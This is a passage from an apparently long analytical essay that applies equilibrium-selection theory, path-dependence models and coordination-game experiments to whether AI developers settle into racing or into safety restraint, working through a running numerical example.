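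Harsanyi and Selten derive this criterion for two-player, two-choice games from a short list of axioms. One axiom requires the ranking to depend only on which choice is best for each belief about what the other player will do. As a result, adding very large shared benefits can leave the risk-dominant outcome unchanged. Suppose each developer gets an extra 10 whenever its rival restrains, regardless of its own choice. Joint restraint then gives each developer 14, and lone racing gives the racer 13, while the other payoffs stay the same. The threshold is still two-thirds, so racing is still risk-dominant, although joint restraint is now worth seven times as much as joint racing.

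Their theory also includes a procedure for players whose first guesses about each other clash. Each player gradually gives less weight to its guess and more to the other's current plan. Say developer A thinks B is 90 per cent likely to restrain, while B thinks A is only 50 per cent likely to. A plans to restrain and B plans to race. A would switch to racing once it gave B's current plan a weight of 26 per cent, whereas B would switch to restraint only at 33 per cent. A therefore switches first, and both end up racing. If B had started at 60 per cent, it would have switched at 17 per cent, before A did, and both would have restrained. The procedure therefore selects an equilibrium once the guesses are given, but the result is sensitive to those guesses.

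Harsanyi later proposed a different approach in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995). He measures the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy, uses these measures to estimate how likely each equilibrium is to emerge, and selects the most probable one. In the running example, a measure based on what a developer loses by switching strategy alone would favour racing, because that loss is twice as large under joint racing as under joint restraint.

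### How slight private uncertainty spreads

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave another argument for risk dominance in 1993. In their model, called a global game, each player knows the payoffs almost exactly but has slightly different information from the others.

To apply it here, let x be what each developer gets when both race, and let a lone racer get x + 1. Each still gets 4 if both restrain, and a developer that restrains alone still gets 0. The running example is the case where x is 2. A developer should restrain if it thinks the chance that its rival will restrain is above x/3. If x is below 0, perhaps because a race would almost certainly end in disaster, it should restrain whatever its rival does. If x is above 3, it should race whatever its rival does, and between 3 and 4 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If x is between 0 and 3, joint restraint and a race are both equilibria.

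Suppose x is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 4, and each developer privately estimates it to within 0.1.

1. A developer whose estimate is above 3 races, because racing is better whatever its rival does.
2. A developer whose estimate is 2.95 sees a 28 per cent chance that its rival's estimate is above 3, in which case the rival will race. It would have to be 98 per cent sure of its rival's restraint to restrain itself, so it races too.
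3. The same argument covers every estimate down to 2.86. Developers can work this out about each other, so a developer just below 2.86 now has to fear a rival just above it. Repeating the argument lowers the cutoff to 2.74, then to 2.64, and after about fourteen steps it falls below 2.
4. The cutoff stops falling at 1.5. A developer with that estimate thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be above or below its own, so it sees a one-half chance of restraint, which is exactly the 1.5/3 that it needs.

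The argument also works upwards from 0, where restraint is the obvious choice, and again stops at 1.5. Developers therefore restrain if their estimates are below 1.5 and race if they are above it. In the running example both estimates are between 1.9 and 2.1, so both developers race. Each knows that joint restraint is an equilibrium and would prefer it. They race because of a chain of doubts about what the other thinks, which leads back to cases where racing is the obvious choice. More accurate estimates add steps to the chain but don't change the cutoff.

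The cost to the developers is greatest just above the cutoff. There they get about 1.5 each when joint restraint would have paid 4.

With ten developers, a developer at the cutoff considers every number of restrainers among the other nine, from none to all, equally likely. It therefore expects half of them to restrain on average, and the cutoff is again 1.5. This result depends on payoffs rising linearly with the number of restrainers. If restraint benefited developers only when nearly all of them restrained, the cutoff would be lower and developers would race in more cases.

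*Inertial Coordination Games* (Koh, Li and Uzui, 2025) says the broad lesson of this literature is that vanishing private uncertainty selects risk-dominant outcomes. It treats Carlsson and van Damme's model as a special case of a process of learning over time.

Public information can restore both equilibria. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin studied players who share a public signal in addition to their private ones. The public signal helps each player predict the other's estimate. That estimate is no longer equally likely to fall on either side of the cutoff, so the players' doubts about each other need not build up until only one equilibrium remains.

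Suppose a published report estimates x at 2 with a standard error of 0.25, and each developer's private estimate has a standard error of 0.2, with normally distributed errors. In one equilibrium, each developer restrains whenever its combined estimate is below about 2.98. In another, it races whenever that estimate is above about 0, so both restraint and racing are possible again near 2. If the private standard error is below about 0.15, developers rely less on the report and only racing remains possible there. Restraint could therefore be possible in more cases when every developer reads the same safety test results than when each keeps equally accurate results to itself.

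Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz raised a deeper objection in 2007. They proved that, if enough kinds of payoff uncertainty are possible, an analyst can choose doubts, even very slight ones, that select any outcome rational players could reach. In the running example, the following doubts select restraint. A developer of type 0 knows that racing is worse for it whatever its rival does. A developer of type 1 knows that x is 2, but thinks its rival has a 70 per cent chance of being type 0 and a 30 per cent chance of being type 2. Type 2 thinks its rival has a 70 per cent chance of being type 1 and a 30 per cent chance of being type 3, and so on.

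Type 0 chooses restraint. Type 1 is therefore at least 70 per cent sure that its rival will choose restraint, which is above the two-thirds threshold, so it does the same. The same reasoning applies to every later type. A developer of type 20 knows that x is 2, knows that its rival knows this, and so on through many levels. Its beliefs are very close to those in the original game, yet restraint is its only reasonable choice.

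There is a reason to take the doubts that favour racing more seriously than those that favour restraint. If the developers agree on how common the types are, the 70 per cent beliefs are justified only if type 0 is present in four out of seven pairings. An obvious reason for restraint is then common, even though it is remote from type 20's point of view. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris showed in 1997 that risk-dominant outcomes survive when players share a prior belief and unusual payoffs are rare in it. Under those conditions, the running example has an equilibrium in which both developers race nearly all the time. This supports the prediction of racing only if developers start from common beliefs about how likely the unusual cases are, and two companies that disagree about the danger of advanced AI may not.

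### Counting mistakes among ten developers

Models of stochastic evolution give a similar prediction but assume that players reason much less. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a finite group in which strategies that are currently more successful spread, while random changes, called mutations, keep disturbing the process. In two-player, two-choice games like the stag hunt, the risk-dominant equilibrium prevails in the long run if the group is large enough.

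In each period, each of the ten developers from the first section plans its best reply to the others' last choices but sometimes does the opposite by mistake. Best replies lead to restraint only when at least seven developers restrain, so four simultaneous mistakes are enough to undo universal restraint, while undoing universal racing takes seven.

At a mistake rate of 5 per cent, four or more of ten developers err in the same period about once in 1,000 periods, and seven or more about once in 12 million. The table shows how these waiting times change with the mistake rate.

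| Chance of a mistake | Average wait to leave restraint | Average wait to leave racing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 78 periods | 110,000 periods |
| 5 per cent | 1,000 periods | 12 million periods |
| 1 per cent | 500,000 periods | 860 billion periods |

Over a very long time, a group with a 5 per cent mistake rate spends about one period in 12,500 under restraint. At 1 per cent, it spends about one in 1.7 million. Racing is the stochastically stable equilibrium here, meaning that players still spend most of their time in it as the mistake rate shrinks to zero. The starting point doesn't affect these long-run proportions, because mistakes can move the group from any state to any other, and even a group that starts with a perfect record of restraint eventually departs from it.

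In a related model, also from 1993, H. Peyton Young assumed that players look at a sample of recent games and usually play the best reply to it. If everyone has been showing restraint, racing becomes the best reply once about a third of the players in the sample race by mistake. A shift from racing back to restraint takes mistakes by about two-thirds, so racing is stochastically stable in his model too.

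With only two developers, counting mistakes doesn't favor either equilibrium, because a single mistake is enough to disturb both. If one developer restrains and the other races, each then plays the best reply to the other's last choice, so they keep swapping places. The next mistake by a single developer is equally likely to lead to joint restraint or joint racing. In the long run the pair spends equal time in each, so this model predicts racing only for larger groups.

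### How long is the long run?

Glenn Ellison pointed out in 1993 that the predicted outcome may take far too long to arrive. If the ten developers revise their policies every three months and make mistakes 5 per cent of the time, a group that starts with restraint keeps to it for about 250 years on average, and has a 96 per cent chance of doing so for the first ten. Racing is stochastically stable throughout, but knowing this barely helps predict the first decade, for which the starting point is a much better guide. The average wait grows very quickly with the size of the group, because a larger group needs more simultaneous mistakes to switch.

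Ellison also showed that the wait can be much shorter if players respond only to their neighbours. Suppose the ten developers stand in a circle and each plays only against the two next to it. Each then prefers restraint only if both neighbours restrain. If two adjacent developers race by mistake in the same period, each gives the other a reason to keep racing, and the developers on either side join them in the next period. Without further mistakes, all ten are racing four periods later. At a 5 per cent mistake rate, such a pair appears about once in 42 periods, and mistakes in different periods can combine to start a race even sooner.

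Restraint doesn't spread in the same way. If a few neighbouring developers in a circle of racers show restraint, the two at the ends of the group start racing in each period, because each has a neighbour that races. Early restraint could therefore outlast the technology if each developer responds to the whole industry, but it could collapse within a few years if each responds mainly to its closest competitors.

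### Who makes mistakes, and when?

The mistake count assumes that mistakes are as likely under restraint as under racing. But Bergin and Lipman (1996) prove in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* that if mistake rates can vary with the situation, suitable rates can select any equilibrium that would last without mistakes. An equilibrium that takes fewer mistakes to undo can still last longer if those mistakes are rare enough.

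In their own example, one strategy pays 8 when both players use it and the other pays 6, but the strategy that pays 6 is risk-dominant. Mistakes happen with probability ε in the basin of the risk-dominant equilibrium and εᵃ in the basin of the better one. In a large population, the better equilibrium is selected if a > 1.5. In the ten-developer game, restraint is stochastically stable if four mistakes under restraint are less likely than seven under racing, which requires 4a > 7, or a > 1.75.

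Bergin and Lipman note that the result does not change if the ratio between the mistake rates stays constant as both approach zero. But real mistake rates are not close to zero. If developers err 5 per cent of the time under racing, restraint lasts longer than racing when they err less than about 0.45 per cent of the time under restraint, roughly one-eleventh as often.

Such a difference may be plausible if mistakes are experiments. Bergin and Lipman argue that players should then experiment less when their payoffs are high. Developers who each get 4 from joint restraint have little reason to try something else, while racers who get 2 may experiment in the hope of reaching the better outcome. But Bergin and Lipman also mention Roger Myerson's argument that mistakes that lose a player more should be rarer, which favours racing in the running example. A developer who alone leaves joint restraint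 loses 1, while one who alone leaves joint racing loses 2. The prediction therefore depends on why developers depart from their usual conduct, which cannot be learned by counting mistakes.

The assumption that mistakes are random and independent fits a few large companies poorly. A company may drop a safety test because of a technical breakthrough or a new investor, and the same news can affect its rivals. If an event makes the whole industry reconsider once every hundred periods, it matters more than the chance of four separate mistakes.

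Random mistakes undo restraint more easily than racing, but developers can also change course together on purpose, which favours restraint. If seven of ten racing developers switch to restraint together, each immediately gets 2.67 instead of 2, and the other three then have a reason to join. If four developers abandon universal restraint together, each gets 2.67 instead of 4. Groups acting in their own interest therefore have a reason to undo racing and none to undo restraint, though developers may not be able to organise such a move.

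### Learning rules that select restraint

Recent work has made departures from players' usual behavior part of the learning rule, which can change the predicted outcome. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026), each player holds a belief about how its opponents act and nearly always plays the best reply to it. From time to time, the player tests this belief against what it has observed and, if the belief fails, draws a new one at random. A player whose belief passes usually keeps it, but sometimes explores by drawing a new one anyway, and does so less often the higher the payoff it expects.

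In the long run, this rule selects approximate equilibria in which the worst-off player gets as much as possible, provided all players adjust their exploration to payoffs in the same way. The worst-off developer gets 4 under joint restraint and 2 under joint racing, so the rule would select restraint in the running example. For instance, if each developer explores with probability 0.1 to the power of its payoff, it explores once in 10,000 tests under restraint and once in 100 under racing. One developer's exploration can make its rival's belief fail the next test, and both may then draw new beliefs that lead to the other equilibrium. This switch doesn't require a certain number of simultaneous mistakes, so the size of racing's basin of attraction no longer keeps developers there.

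Other learning rules discussed by Wang and Wu lead to different predictions. Under log-linear learning, mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. This would favour racing in the running example, because a developer loses more by leaving joint racing than by leaving joint restraint. Another rule adjusts experimentation to payoffs and selects the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. That would be restraint, which has a total of 8, compared with 4 for racing. These rules are all sensible ways to learn, yet they can lead to opposite long-run outcomes in the same game.

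In Wang and Wu's model, letting players base their choices on a longer public record either raises the payoff of the worst-off player in the selected outcome or leaves it unchanged. Their main application is a market in which firms repeatedly choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough and see each other's conduct clearly enough, they collude even though nobody programmed them to maximise joint profits, and every selected outcome gives even the least profitable firm more than it would get under ordinary competition.

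If each round of the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, memory could matter even more, because developers can sustain restraint only if they can respond to past racing. If they can respond and are patient enough, this learning rule would favour restraint. But the rule applies to players who test their beliefs over very many rounds, and frontier developers may not get that many.

Theories based on risk dominance, private uncertainty or equally likely mistakes therefore predict racing. Theories predict restraint only if they appeal directly to shared benefits or assume that players experiment less when they are doing well. In all of these theories, the industry's first choice has no lasting effect on the predicted outcome. It affects only how long the industry takes to reach that outcome, which in the example is longer than any company plans ahead.

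## When do early choices persist in theory?

An early choice persists only if some mechanism sustains it. Economists have modelled several possible mechanisms, including the effect of past conduct on current payoffs, switching costs, and investments that are worthwhile only if others make them too. In each model, the starting point determines the outcome only under some conditions.

### A contest between learning and doubt

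Koh and colleagues study players who choose again in every period. In AI terms, a developer's payoff from restraint has two parts. One is a fixed quantity θ, called the fundamental, which measures how attractive restraint is in itself. The other is the share of developers who showed restraint in the previous period. The payoff from racing is always c.

The running example fits this form with c = 1 and θ = 1/3. In that example, the advantage of restraint over racing was 3p − 2. Dividing by 3 doesn't change anyone's choice and gives p − 2/3, or (1/3 + p) − 1. The only difference is that p now refers to the previous period.

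If everyone knows θ, the starting share decides the outcome, as it did for the ten developers in the first section. Starting above two-thirds leads to lasting restraint, and starting below it leads to lasting racing.

Now suppose that developers don't know θ. Each receives private news about it in every period, and none sees what the others have done. The precision of a developer's belief is one divided by its variance, so it rises as the developer becomes more certain. The theorem is that the risk-dominant choice wins in the long run, whatever the starting share, if and only if precision grows more slowly than the square of time. (Strictly, the proof covers growth that is slower or faster by some power of time, and leaves the exact borderline open.)

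Ordinary learning is slow by this standard, because precision grows in proportion to time if each period brings an equally informative report. At this rate, the industry in the running example ends up racing whether it starts with 90 per cent restraint or 10 per cent.

### How slow learning erases the first move

Suppose each report in the industry that starts at 90 per cent has a typical error of 0.05. Everyone knows the starting share, so in the first period a developer shows restraint if its estimate of θ is above 0.1. Nearly every estimate is close to 0.33, so practically all developers show restraint.

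In the second period, a developer must guess what the others did in the first. If its own estimate were 0.1, it would think that about half of the others had estimates below 0.1 and had raced. Restraint would then be worth about 0.1 + 0.5, which is less than 1, so it would race. The cutoff rises to 0.16. In the third period, developers must allow for rivals with estimates just below 0.16, and the cutoff rises to 0.20. Almost nobody has an estimate that low, but each rise causes the next. The reasoning resembles the chain of doubts in a global game, spread out over time.

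Whether the cutoff keeps rising depends on how fast developers learn. Its steps never get larger and cannot add up to more than 1, so the step in period t is at most about 1/t. If precision grows more slowly than t², the typical error in a developer's belief shrinks more slowly than 1/t, and the step eventually becomes tiny compared with the error. A developer at the cutoff then thinks each rival was equally likely to have been above or below the previous cutoff, so it expects half of the others to have shown restraint. It is indifferent only if its estimate is 1 − 1/2, so the cutoff ends at 0.5 wherever it started. The true value, 0.33, is below that, so every developer races.

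Fast learning stops the process early. Suppose developers meet in random pairs each period and share everything they know, which doubles their precision each time. With the same start and the same first report, the cutoff rises to about 0.27 and stops. By then developers are so sure of θ, and of one another's estimates, that the doubts stop spreading and restraint lasts.

Learning faster than the square of time isn't always enough, however, because the theorem shows only that the first move then decides the outcome for some values of θ. If the industry starts at 70 per cent, just above the threshold share, the same doubling of precision preserves restraint when the first report has an error of 0.01, but not when the error is 0.05. Early information matters more than later information because it limits doubts before they accumulate. But good early information can't protect restraint permanently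 if learning is slow afterwards.

Slow learning can also overcome a bad start. If θ were 0.6, restraint would be risk-dominant, with a threshold share of 40 per cent. An industry in which only 20 per cent of developers began with restraint would race forever if everyone knew θ, but would eventually switch to restraint if developers learned θ slowly.

In one version of the model, developers also get noisy private news of one another's past conduct. According to the model's formula, news of constant accuracy multiplies the precision of their information by a fixed factor each period, so they learn quickly. Seeing what rivals did could therefore help a first move persist. But this news is unusually informative. It can distinguish an industry that is securely restrained from one that is close to abandoning restraint, even when nearly every developer in both is showing restraint, which real observers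 would find hard to do.

Koh and colleagues show that the long-run result is the same with a finite number of players, but they still assume that players look only at their payoff in the current period. That assumption matters for a small industry, where one of ten large companies might show restraint partly to influence the other nine.

### Why the change can be sudden

With one report per period, each with an error of 0.05, and a start at 90 per cent, more than 99 per cent of developers show restraint in each of the first seven periods. The share then falls quickly.

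| Period | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per cent showing restraint | 99 | 98 | 91 | 78 | 57 | 34 | 16 | 6 | 2 |

Restraint collapses even though nothing happens to the industry in period 9. The cutoff has been rising since the beginning, but it has no visible effect until it reaches the range of developers' estimates. By then the estimates are close together, so the cutoff passes most of them within a few periods. With more accurate reports (an error of 0.01), restraint would last about 150 periods, but most of the collapse would still take only about five. If the reports were very inaccurate, the estimates would be widely spread and restraint would decline gradually.

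A long record of restraint is therefore weak evidence that restraint is secure. Koh and colleagues note that economists usually attribute sudden shifts of this kind to a shock or new public information, but the shifts in their own model require neither.

### When expectations can override the past

Koh and colleagues' developers look back to work out what the others have done, whereas Krugman (1989), in *History vs. Expectations*, considers people who look ahead. He challenges the common assumption that people move gradually towards whichever choice offers the higher payoff today, so that the starting point decides the end point. He argues that people would only move gradually if moving were costly, in which case they should also care about future payoffs, which depend on what everyone else will choose.

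In Krugman's model, workers choose between two industries, the first of which pays better the more people work in it. The faster workers move, the more each move costs. The starting point always determines the outcome if r² is greater than 4βγ, where r is the interest rate, β is how strongly the first industry's pay rises with its number of workers, and γ is the speed of adjustment, which is high when moving is cheap. If r² is less than 4βγ, there is a range of starting points, which Krugman calls the overlap, from which either outcome is possible and the economy goes wherever everyone expects it to go. Outside the overlap, the starting point still determines the outcome.

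The same mathematics applies to the running example if the share of the industry's work done under restraint changes gradually. The advantage of restraint grows by 3 as the share goes from 0 to 1, so β = 3. Suppose the share rises by 2 percentage points a year for each unit of discounted future advantage that developers expect from restraint. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a permanent advantage of 1 would then move the entire industry to restraint in five years.

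| Discount rate per year | Starting shares from which either outcome is possible |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10 to 100 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 50 to 100 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 62 to 76 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 66 to 68 per cent |
| 50 per cent | None |

Early choices constrain patient developers much less. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, even universal restraint can unravel if everyone comes to expect a race, and an industry with only a fifth of its work under restraint can reach universal restraint if everyone expects that. At 50 per cent, developers give the industry's future so little weight that they follow today's payoffs, and the two-thirds threshold exactly separates the outcomes. A developer that expects the race to end in a few years has a high discount rate, so early choices matter more in short races.

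Slower adjustment has the same effect. If change takes long enough, payoffs stay near their present level for years whatever people expect, so nobody has a reason to move on expectations alone.

Inside the overlap, Krugman's model does little to predict which outcome will occur. It even allows the industry to swing back and forth, or to stay where it is while everyone waits for a change they expect at some random date. Matsuyama (1991), in *Increasing Returns, Industrialization, and Indeterminacy of Equilibrium*, similarly finds that history alone cannot in general determine where poor economies end up, and that shared expectations often make an escape from poverty possible.

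A small change in assumptions makes history decisive again. In *History and Coordination Failure*, the benefits of more people making the same choice arrive after a delay of any length. If the cost of switching is constant, the starting point then decides the outcome at any positive discount rate. A developer has no reason to switch before the others if it can switch later at the same cost, once their restraint has begun to bring benefits. If every developer reasons this way, none goes first. Expectations can therefore override history only if switching early is worthwhile, for example because switching in a late rush would cost more.

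Both kinds of model treat developers as alike. Herrendorf, Valentinyi and Waldmann argue in *Ruling Out Multiplicity and Indeterminacy* that such models exaggerate the number of possible outcomes because they ignore differences between people. Suppose that 30 per cent of a large industry would show restraint whatever the others did, 30 per cent would race whatever the others did, and the threshold shares of the rest were spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a share x showed restraint last period, the share this period is 0.3 + 0.4x. The share falls to 70, 58 and then 53 per cent if all developers start with restraint, and rises to 30, 42 and then 47 per cent if all start by racing. Both paths approach 50 per cent, so the developers' first choices don't affect the long-run outcome.

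### Increasing returns and the first few draws

In the 1980s the economists W. Brian Arthur and Paul David argued that history matters when a choice has increasing returns, meaning it becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* reproduces an example of Arthur's in which the first adopter would get 10 from technology A or 4 from technology B. Both improve with use, but B improves faster and would be better once more than thirty people had adopted it. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A still more attractive to the second, and nobody ever adopts B.

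David's example was the QWERTY keyboard. He argued that typists didn't learn the rival Dvorak layout because few machines had it, and few machines had it because typists hadn't learned it.

In Arthur's example the result is the same whatever order the adopters arrive in. A Pólya urn shows how chance can affect the result. The urn starts with one green ball and one red. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each ball can stand for a past decision in an AI company, green for restraint and red for racing, if whoever makes the next decision copies a past one chosen at random.

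If the first draw is green, the urn holds two green balls and one red, so the chance that the next is green rises from one-half to two-thirds. Over many draws, the share of green always settles at some value, which can be anywhere between zero and one. After ten draws, every possible number of green draws from none to ten is equally likely.

The first draw has a large and permanent effect. The long-run share of green averages two-thirds if the first draw is green and one-third if it is red. The probability that this share exceeds two-thirds is five in nine after a green first draw and one in nine after a red one. Later draws matter progressively less. In an urn that already holds fifty balls of each colour, one more green draw raises the expected long-run share of green only from 50 to 50.5 per cent. A company's early decisions would therefore have the most effect when it has few precedents.

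The simple urn usually settles on a mixture. Lock-in requires stronger feedback, in which the leading choice gains more than its proportional share. Suppose that each new decision follows the majority of three past decisions drawn at random. If 60 per cent of past decisions were for restraint, the next one is for restraint with a probability of 65 per cent, and if 40 per cent were, the probability is 35 per cent. Whichever choice leads therefore tends to extend its lead. The process ends close to one extreme or the other, and chance in the early decisions helps determine which.

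### What could entrench a norm in an AI company?

David named three conditions for path dependence: the parts of a system must fit together, a common technique must have increasing returns, and investments must be hard to reverse. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, illustrates these conditions with railway gauges. New railways have nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers preferred another, and few lines change gauge unless their neighbours do.

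The following example illustrates how these conditions could apply to AI companies, but it is not evidence that they do. Evaluation practice is the closest parallel to a railway gauge. A safety test is more useful if other developers also run it, because outsiders can then compare the results, and if the company ran it on its own earlier models. A company that dropped the test would lose both comparisons.

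Hiring could entrench a norm of either caution or quick release, because a company may attract applicants who share the norm it is known for, and they later interview the next applicants. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the ‘Carriers of History’?*, compares an organisation's internal communication channels and codes to durable equipment. In an AI company, these channels and codes might include the rule about who can delay a release and the form in which testers report a danger.

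Investment and customers may also make early choices persist. A company that has borrowed to build data centres needs revenue soon, which makes a delay more expensive. Customers who have designed their products on the expectation of a new model every few months may leave if releases slow down. But customers such as hospitals and banks may have come to rely on test results that a company would stop producing if it moved faster.

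In the ten-developer example, suppose that such commitments make a developer change course only if it would gain more than 0.5 per round. If six developers are restraining themselves, they now continue, because each would gain only 0.33 by racing. Without entrenchment, all six would have switched. If seven are restraining themselves, they also continue, but the other three now keep racing, because each would gain only 0.33 by joining them. Entrenchment therefore protects some restraint that would otherwise collapse, but it also raises the number of restrainers needed to bring in the whole industry from seven to eight.

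### Does anyone profit from escaping?

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices often have lasting effects, but doubt that people often stay on a path they know is worse and could feasibly leave. If a better path is available, those who would benefit have a reason to pay for the move, and someone can make money by organising it.

Their example is a choice between two towns in which businesses benefit from having neighbours, so nobody wants to arrive first. A landowner in the better town can offer the first businesses cheap leases and recover the cost from higher rents when others follow. Similarly, the owner of a patent or a technical standard can subsidise the first users of a new technology and recover the cost from later ones.

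They also dispute the standard examples. Some writers held that the Betamax video format was better than VHS and lost through bad luck. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that the main difference was that VHS cassettes held more tape, and buyers wanted longer recordings. Betamax lost despite having the American market nearly to itself for almost two years. VHS outsold it within months of launching there in 1977, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. Liebowitz and Margolis also reject David's account of the keyboard.

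Liebowitz and Margolis argue that fully informed adopters won't lock themselves into a worse technology, because choosing the better one together is a Nash equilibrium. This argument is weaker where no single firm gains by moving first. In the running example, a developer's payoff falls from 2 to 0 if it abandons the race alone. Racing together is therefore also an equilibrium, even when everyone knows every payoff, so information alone isn't enough to end the race.

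A sponsor could pay developers to switch from racing to restraint. Suppose all ten developers are racing and one switches each round. The sponsor pays every developer that has switched what it loses that round by not racing. These payments total 2 in the first round, rise to 4 in the third and fourth, and add up to 18.67 over the first six rounds. The seventh developer needs only a token payment, and the last three then switch for their own benefit. Once all ten show restraint, together they earn 20 more per round than they did when racing, so the gain covers the sponsor's payments in about one round.

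Unlike a landowner, who can charge the businesses that arrive later, a sponsor of restraint cannot charge developers for being in a safer industry. Each developer would benefit from the switch whether or not it had contributed, so each would prefer somebody else to pay. The sponsor would also have to check that the developers it paid were holding back, which is harder than checking that a business has moved to town.

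Liebowitz and Margolis call a bad outcome a remediable error only if some feasible arrangement would improve on it, after counting the cost of making the arrangement. If no sponsor could recover its money, they would not call the race an error of this kind, but the race would still continue. They object to claims that the harm is avoidable, and do not dispute that early choices can persist.

In a later survey, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their finding to private markets and say that less is known about other settings. AI safety is only partly a private market, because an accident could harm people who never buy an AI product and who have no easy way to pay developers to be careful.

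### What carries the past forward

| Model | What carries the first choice forward | When its influence fades |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | Last period's conduct affects this period's payoffs | Precision grows more slowly than the square of time |
| Krugman | Changing course is costly | Developers are patient and can change cheaply, so expectations take over |
| *History and Coordination Failure* | The benefits of numbers arrive late | Never, at a positive discount rate and a constant cost of moving |
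| Pólya urn | New decisions copy old ones | Never for the first draws, though each later draw counts for less |
| Arthur and David | Adoption raises the value of a choice, and investments are hard to reverse | Someone can organise a switch and recover the cost |

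## Do first moves persist when people play these games?

Since about 1990, experimenters have fixed the payoffs of coordination games, let groups make their first choices and watched whether they ever changed them. The players are mostly volunteers who earn small sums that depend on how they play. How long the first outcome lasts depends heavily on the game.

### Groups that depend on their lowest or middle choice

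*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) studies the minimum-effort game. Each player chooses a level of effort. A player's payoff falls with their own effort and rises with the lowest effort anyone in the group chooses. A production line that can go no faster than its slowest worker works this way. Every level is an equilibrium if the whole group chooses it, and higher levels are better for everyone. AI developers would be in a similar position if an accident at the least careful company would discredit all the others.

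Large groups quickly fell to the lowest level, even when they started well. Some players thought the best choice was too risky, and most based their choices on earlier rounds.

A version with two choices shows why group size matters. Low effort pays 3 whatever the others do. High effort pays 5 if everyone else also chooses it, and 1 otherwise. High effort is therefore the better choice only if the chance that all the others will choose it is above one-half. With one other player, that player must be more than 50 per cent likely to choose it. If the others choose independently, each must be at least about 89 per cent likely when there are six of them, and 95 per cent when there are fourteen. In a group of fifteen whose members are each 90 per cent likely to choose high effort, all of them will do so only about one time in five. The rest of the time, those who chose high effort get 1 and have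 a reason to switch to low effort.

In *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (1991), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil made payoffs depend instead on the median, the middle choice when all choices are ranked. Players chose a number from 1 to 7. The table shows some of the payoffs, taken from Al-Ubaydli's *How large looms the ghost of the past?* (2009).

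| Player's choice | Median is 7 | Median is 5 | Median is 4 | Median is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Players do best if they all choose 7. A player who worries about what the others will choose can pick 3, which guarantees at least 0.50, more than any other choice. Every time van Huyck and colleagues ran this game, the median choice in the first round was also the median in the last. They concluded that the equilibrium depended on the "historical accident of the initial median". Gerard Cachon and Colin Camerer reported similar results in 1996, as did Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann in 2007.

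The payoffs explain why groups stayed where they were. If everyone is choosing 4, a player who tries 5 alone gets 0.95 instead of 1.00. Everyone would get 1.10 if the whole group moved to 5, but one player cannot shift the median, so trying alone just loses that player 0.05 each round. Groups that start high stay high for the same reason, since one careless player can't pull the median down. In the minimum-effort game, by contrast, one careless player is enough to lower everyone's payoff.

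The ten-developer example falls between these two games, since restraint survives three lapses but not four. An early norm of restraint should therefore last longer if developers respond to what most of the industry does than if they respond to its least restrained member.

Crawford (1997) notes in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that the players in these experiments knew all the payoffs and were uncertain only about one another's choices. Groups can therefore settle on a poor outcome even without the private doubts about payoffs that produce racing in a global game.

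### Pairs who change partners

In *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues had pairs play games with several equilibria, some better for both players than others. Pairs did not always reach the best one. Some games also had a dominated strategy, which is worse than some other strategy whatever the opponent does. Rational players should never use one, so its payoffs should not affect the outcome, but changing those payoffs affected which equilibrium players reached.

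An extension of the running example shows how this can happen. Suppose developers have a third option that always gives −1 to whoever chooses it. A developer still thinks its rival is 20 per cent likely to choose this option, and 40 per cent likely to choose each of the others. If restraint yields 8 against the third option and racing yields 3, the expected payoff is 3.2 for restraint and 2.6 for racing. If the 8 and 3 are swapped, the expected payoff is 2.2 for restraint and 3.6 for racing. Joint restraint and joint racing are equilibria in both cases. Ross, Cooper and colleagues explain the results similarly in the 1987 version. In their account, players start by assigning some probability to their opponent cooperating, even if cooperating is a dominated strategy, and then adjust their guesses by a variant of the procedure that Harsanyi and Selten used for clashing expectations.

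In 1992, Cooper and colleagues ran the first experiment on the stag hunt itself, with payoffs that made hunting hare risk-dominant. Players overwhelmingly chose hare. Later experiments had mixed results, and Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight of them, with 970 players in 90 sessions. Players changed partners between rounds, so a session's history is that of the whole group rather than a fixed pair.

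The table shows five games from this data, with the threshold share for hunting stag in each. If payoffs are rescaled so that hunting hare together is worth 0 and hunting stag together is worth 1, the games differ only in what a player loses by hunting stag alone.

| Threshold share | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 8 | Lowest session in round 8 | Highest session in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
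| 33% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 69% | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| 69% | 73% | 53% | 36% | 69% |
| 75% | 60% | 56% | 0% | 100% |
| 80% | 41% | 13% | 0% | 50% |

In the first section's model, developers choose the best reply to the last round, so restraint should spread from above the threshold share and shrink from below it. The averages moved in the predicted direction in four of the five games. The exception is the game with a threshold of 69 per cent, where 73 per cent of players started with stag but only 53 per cent still chose it in round 8. That game is also the closest to the running example, whose threshold is 67 per cent. (The top row comes from a single session of ten players, so it is weak evidence.)

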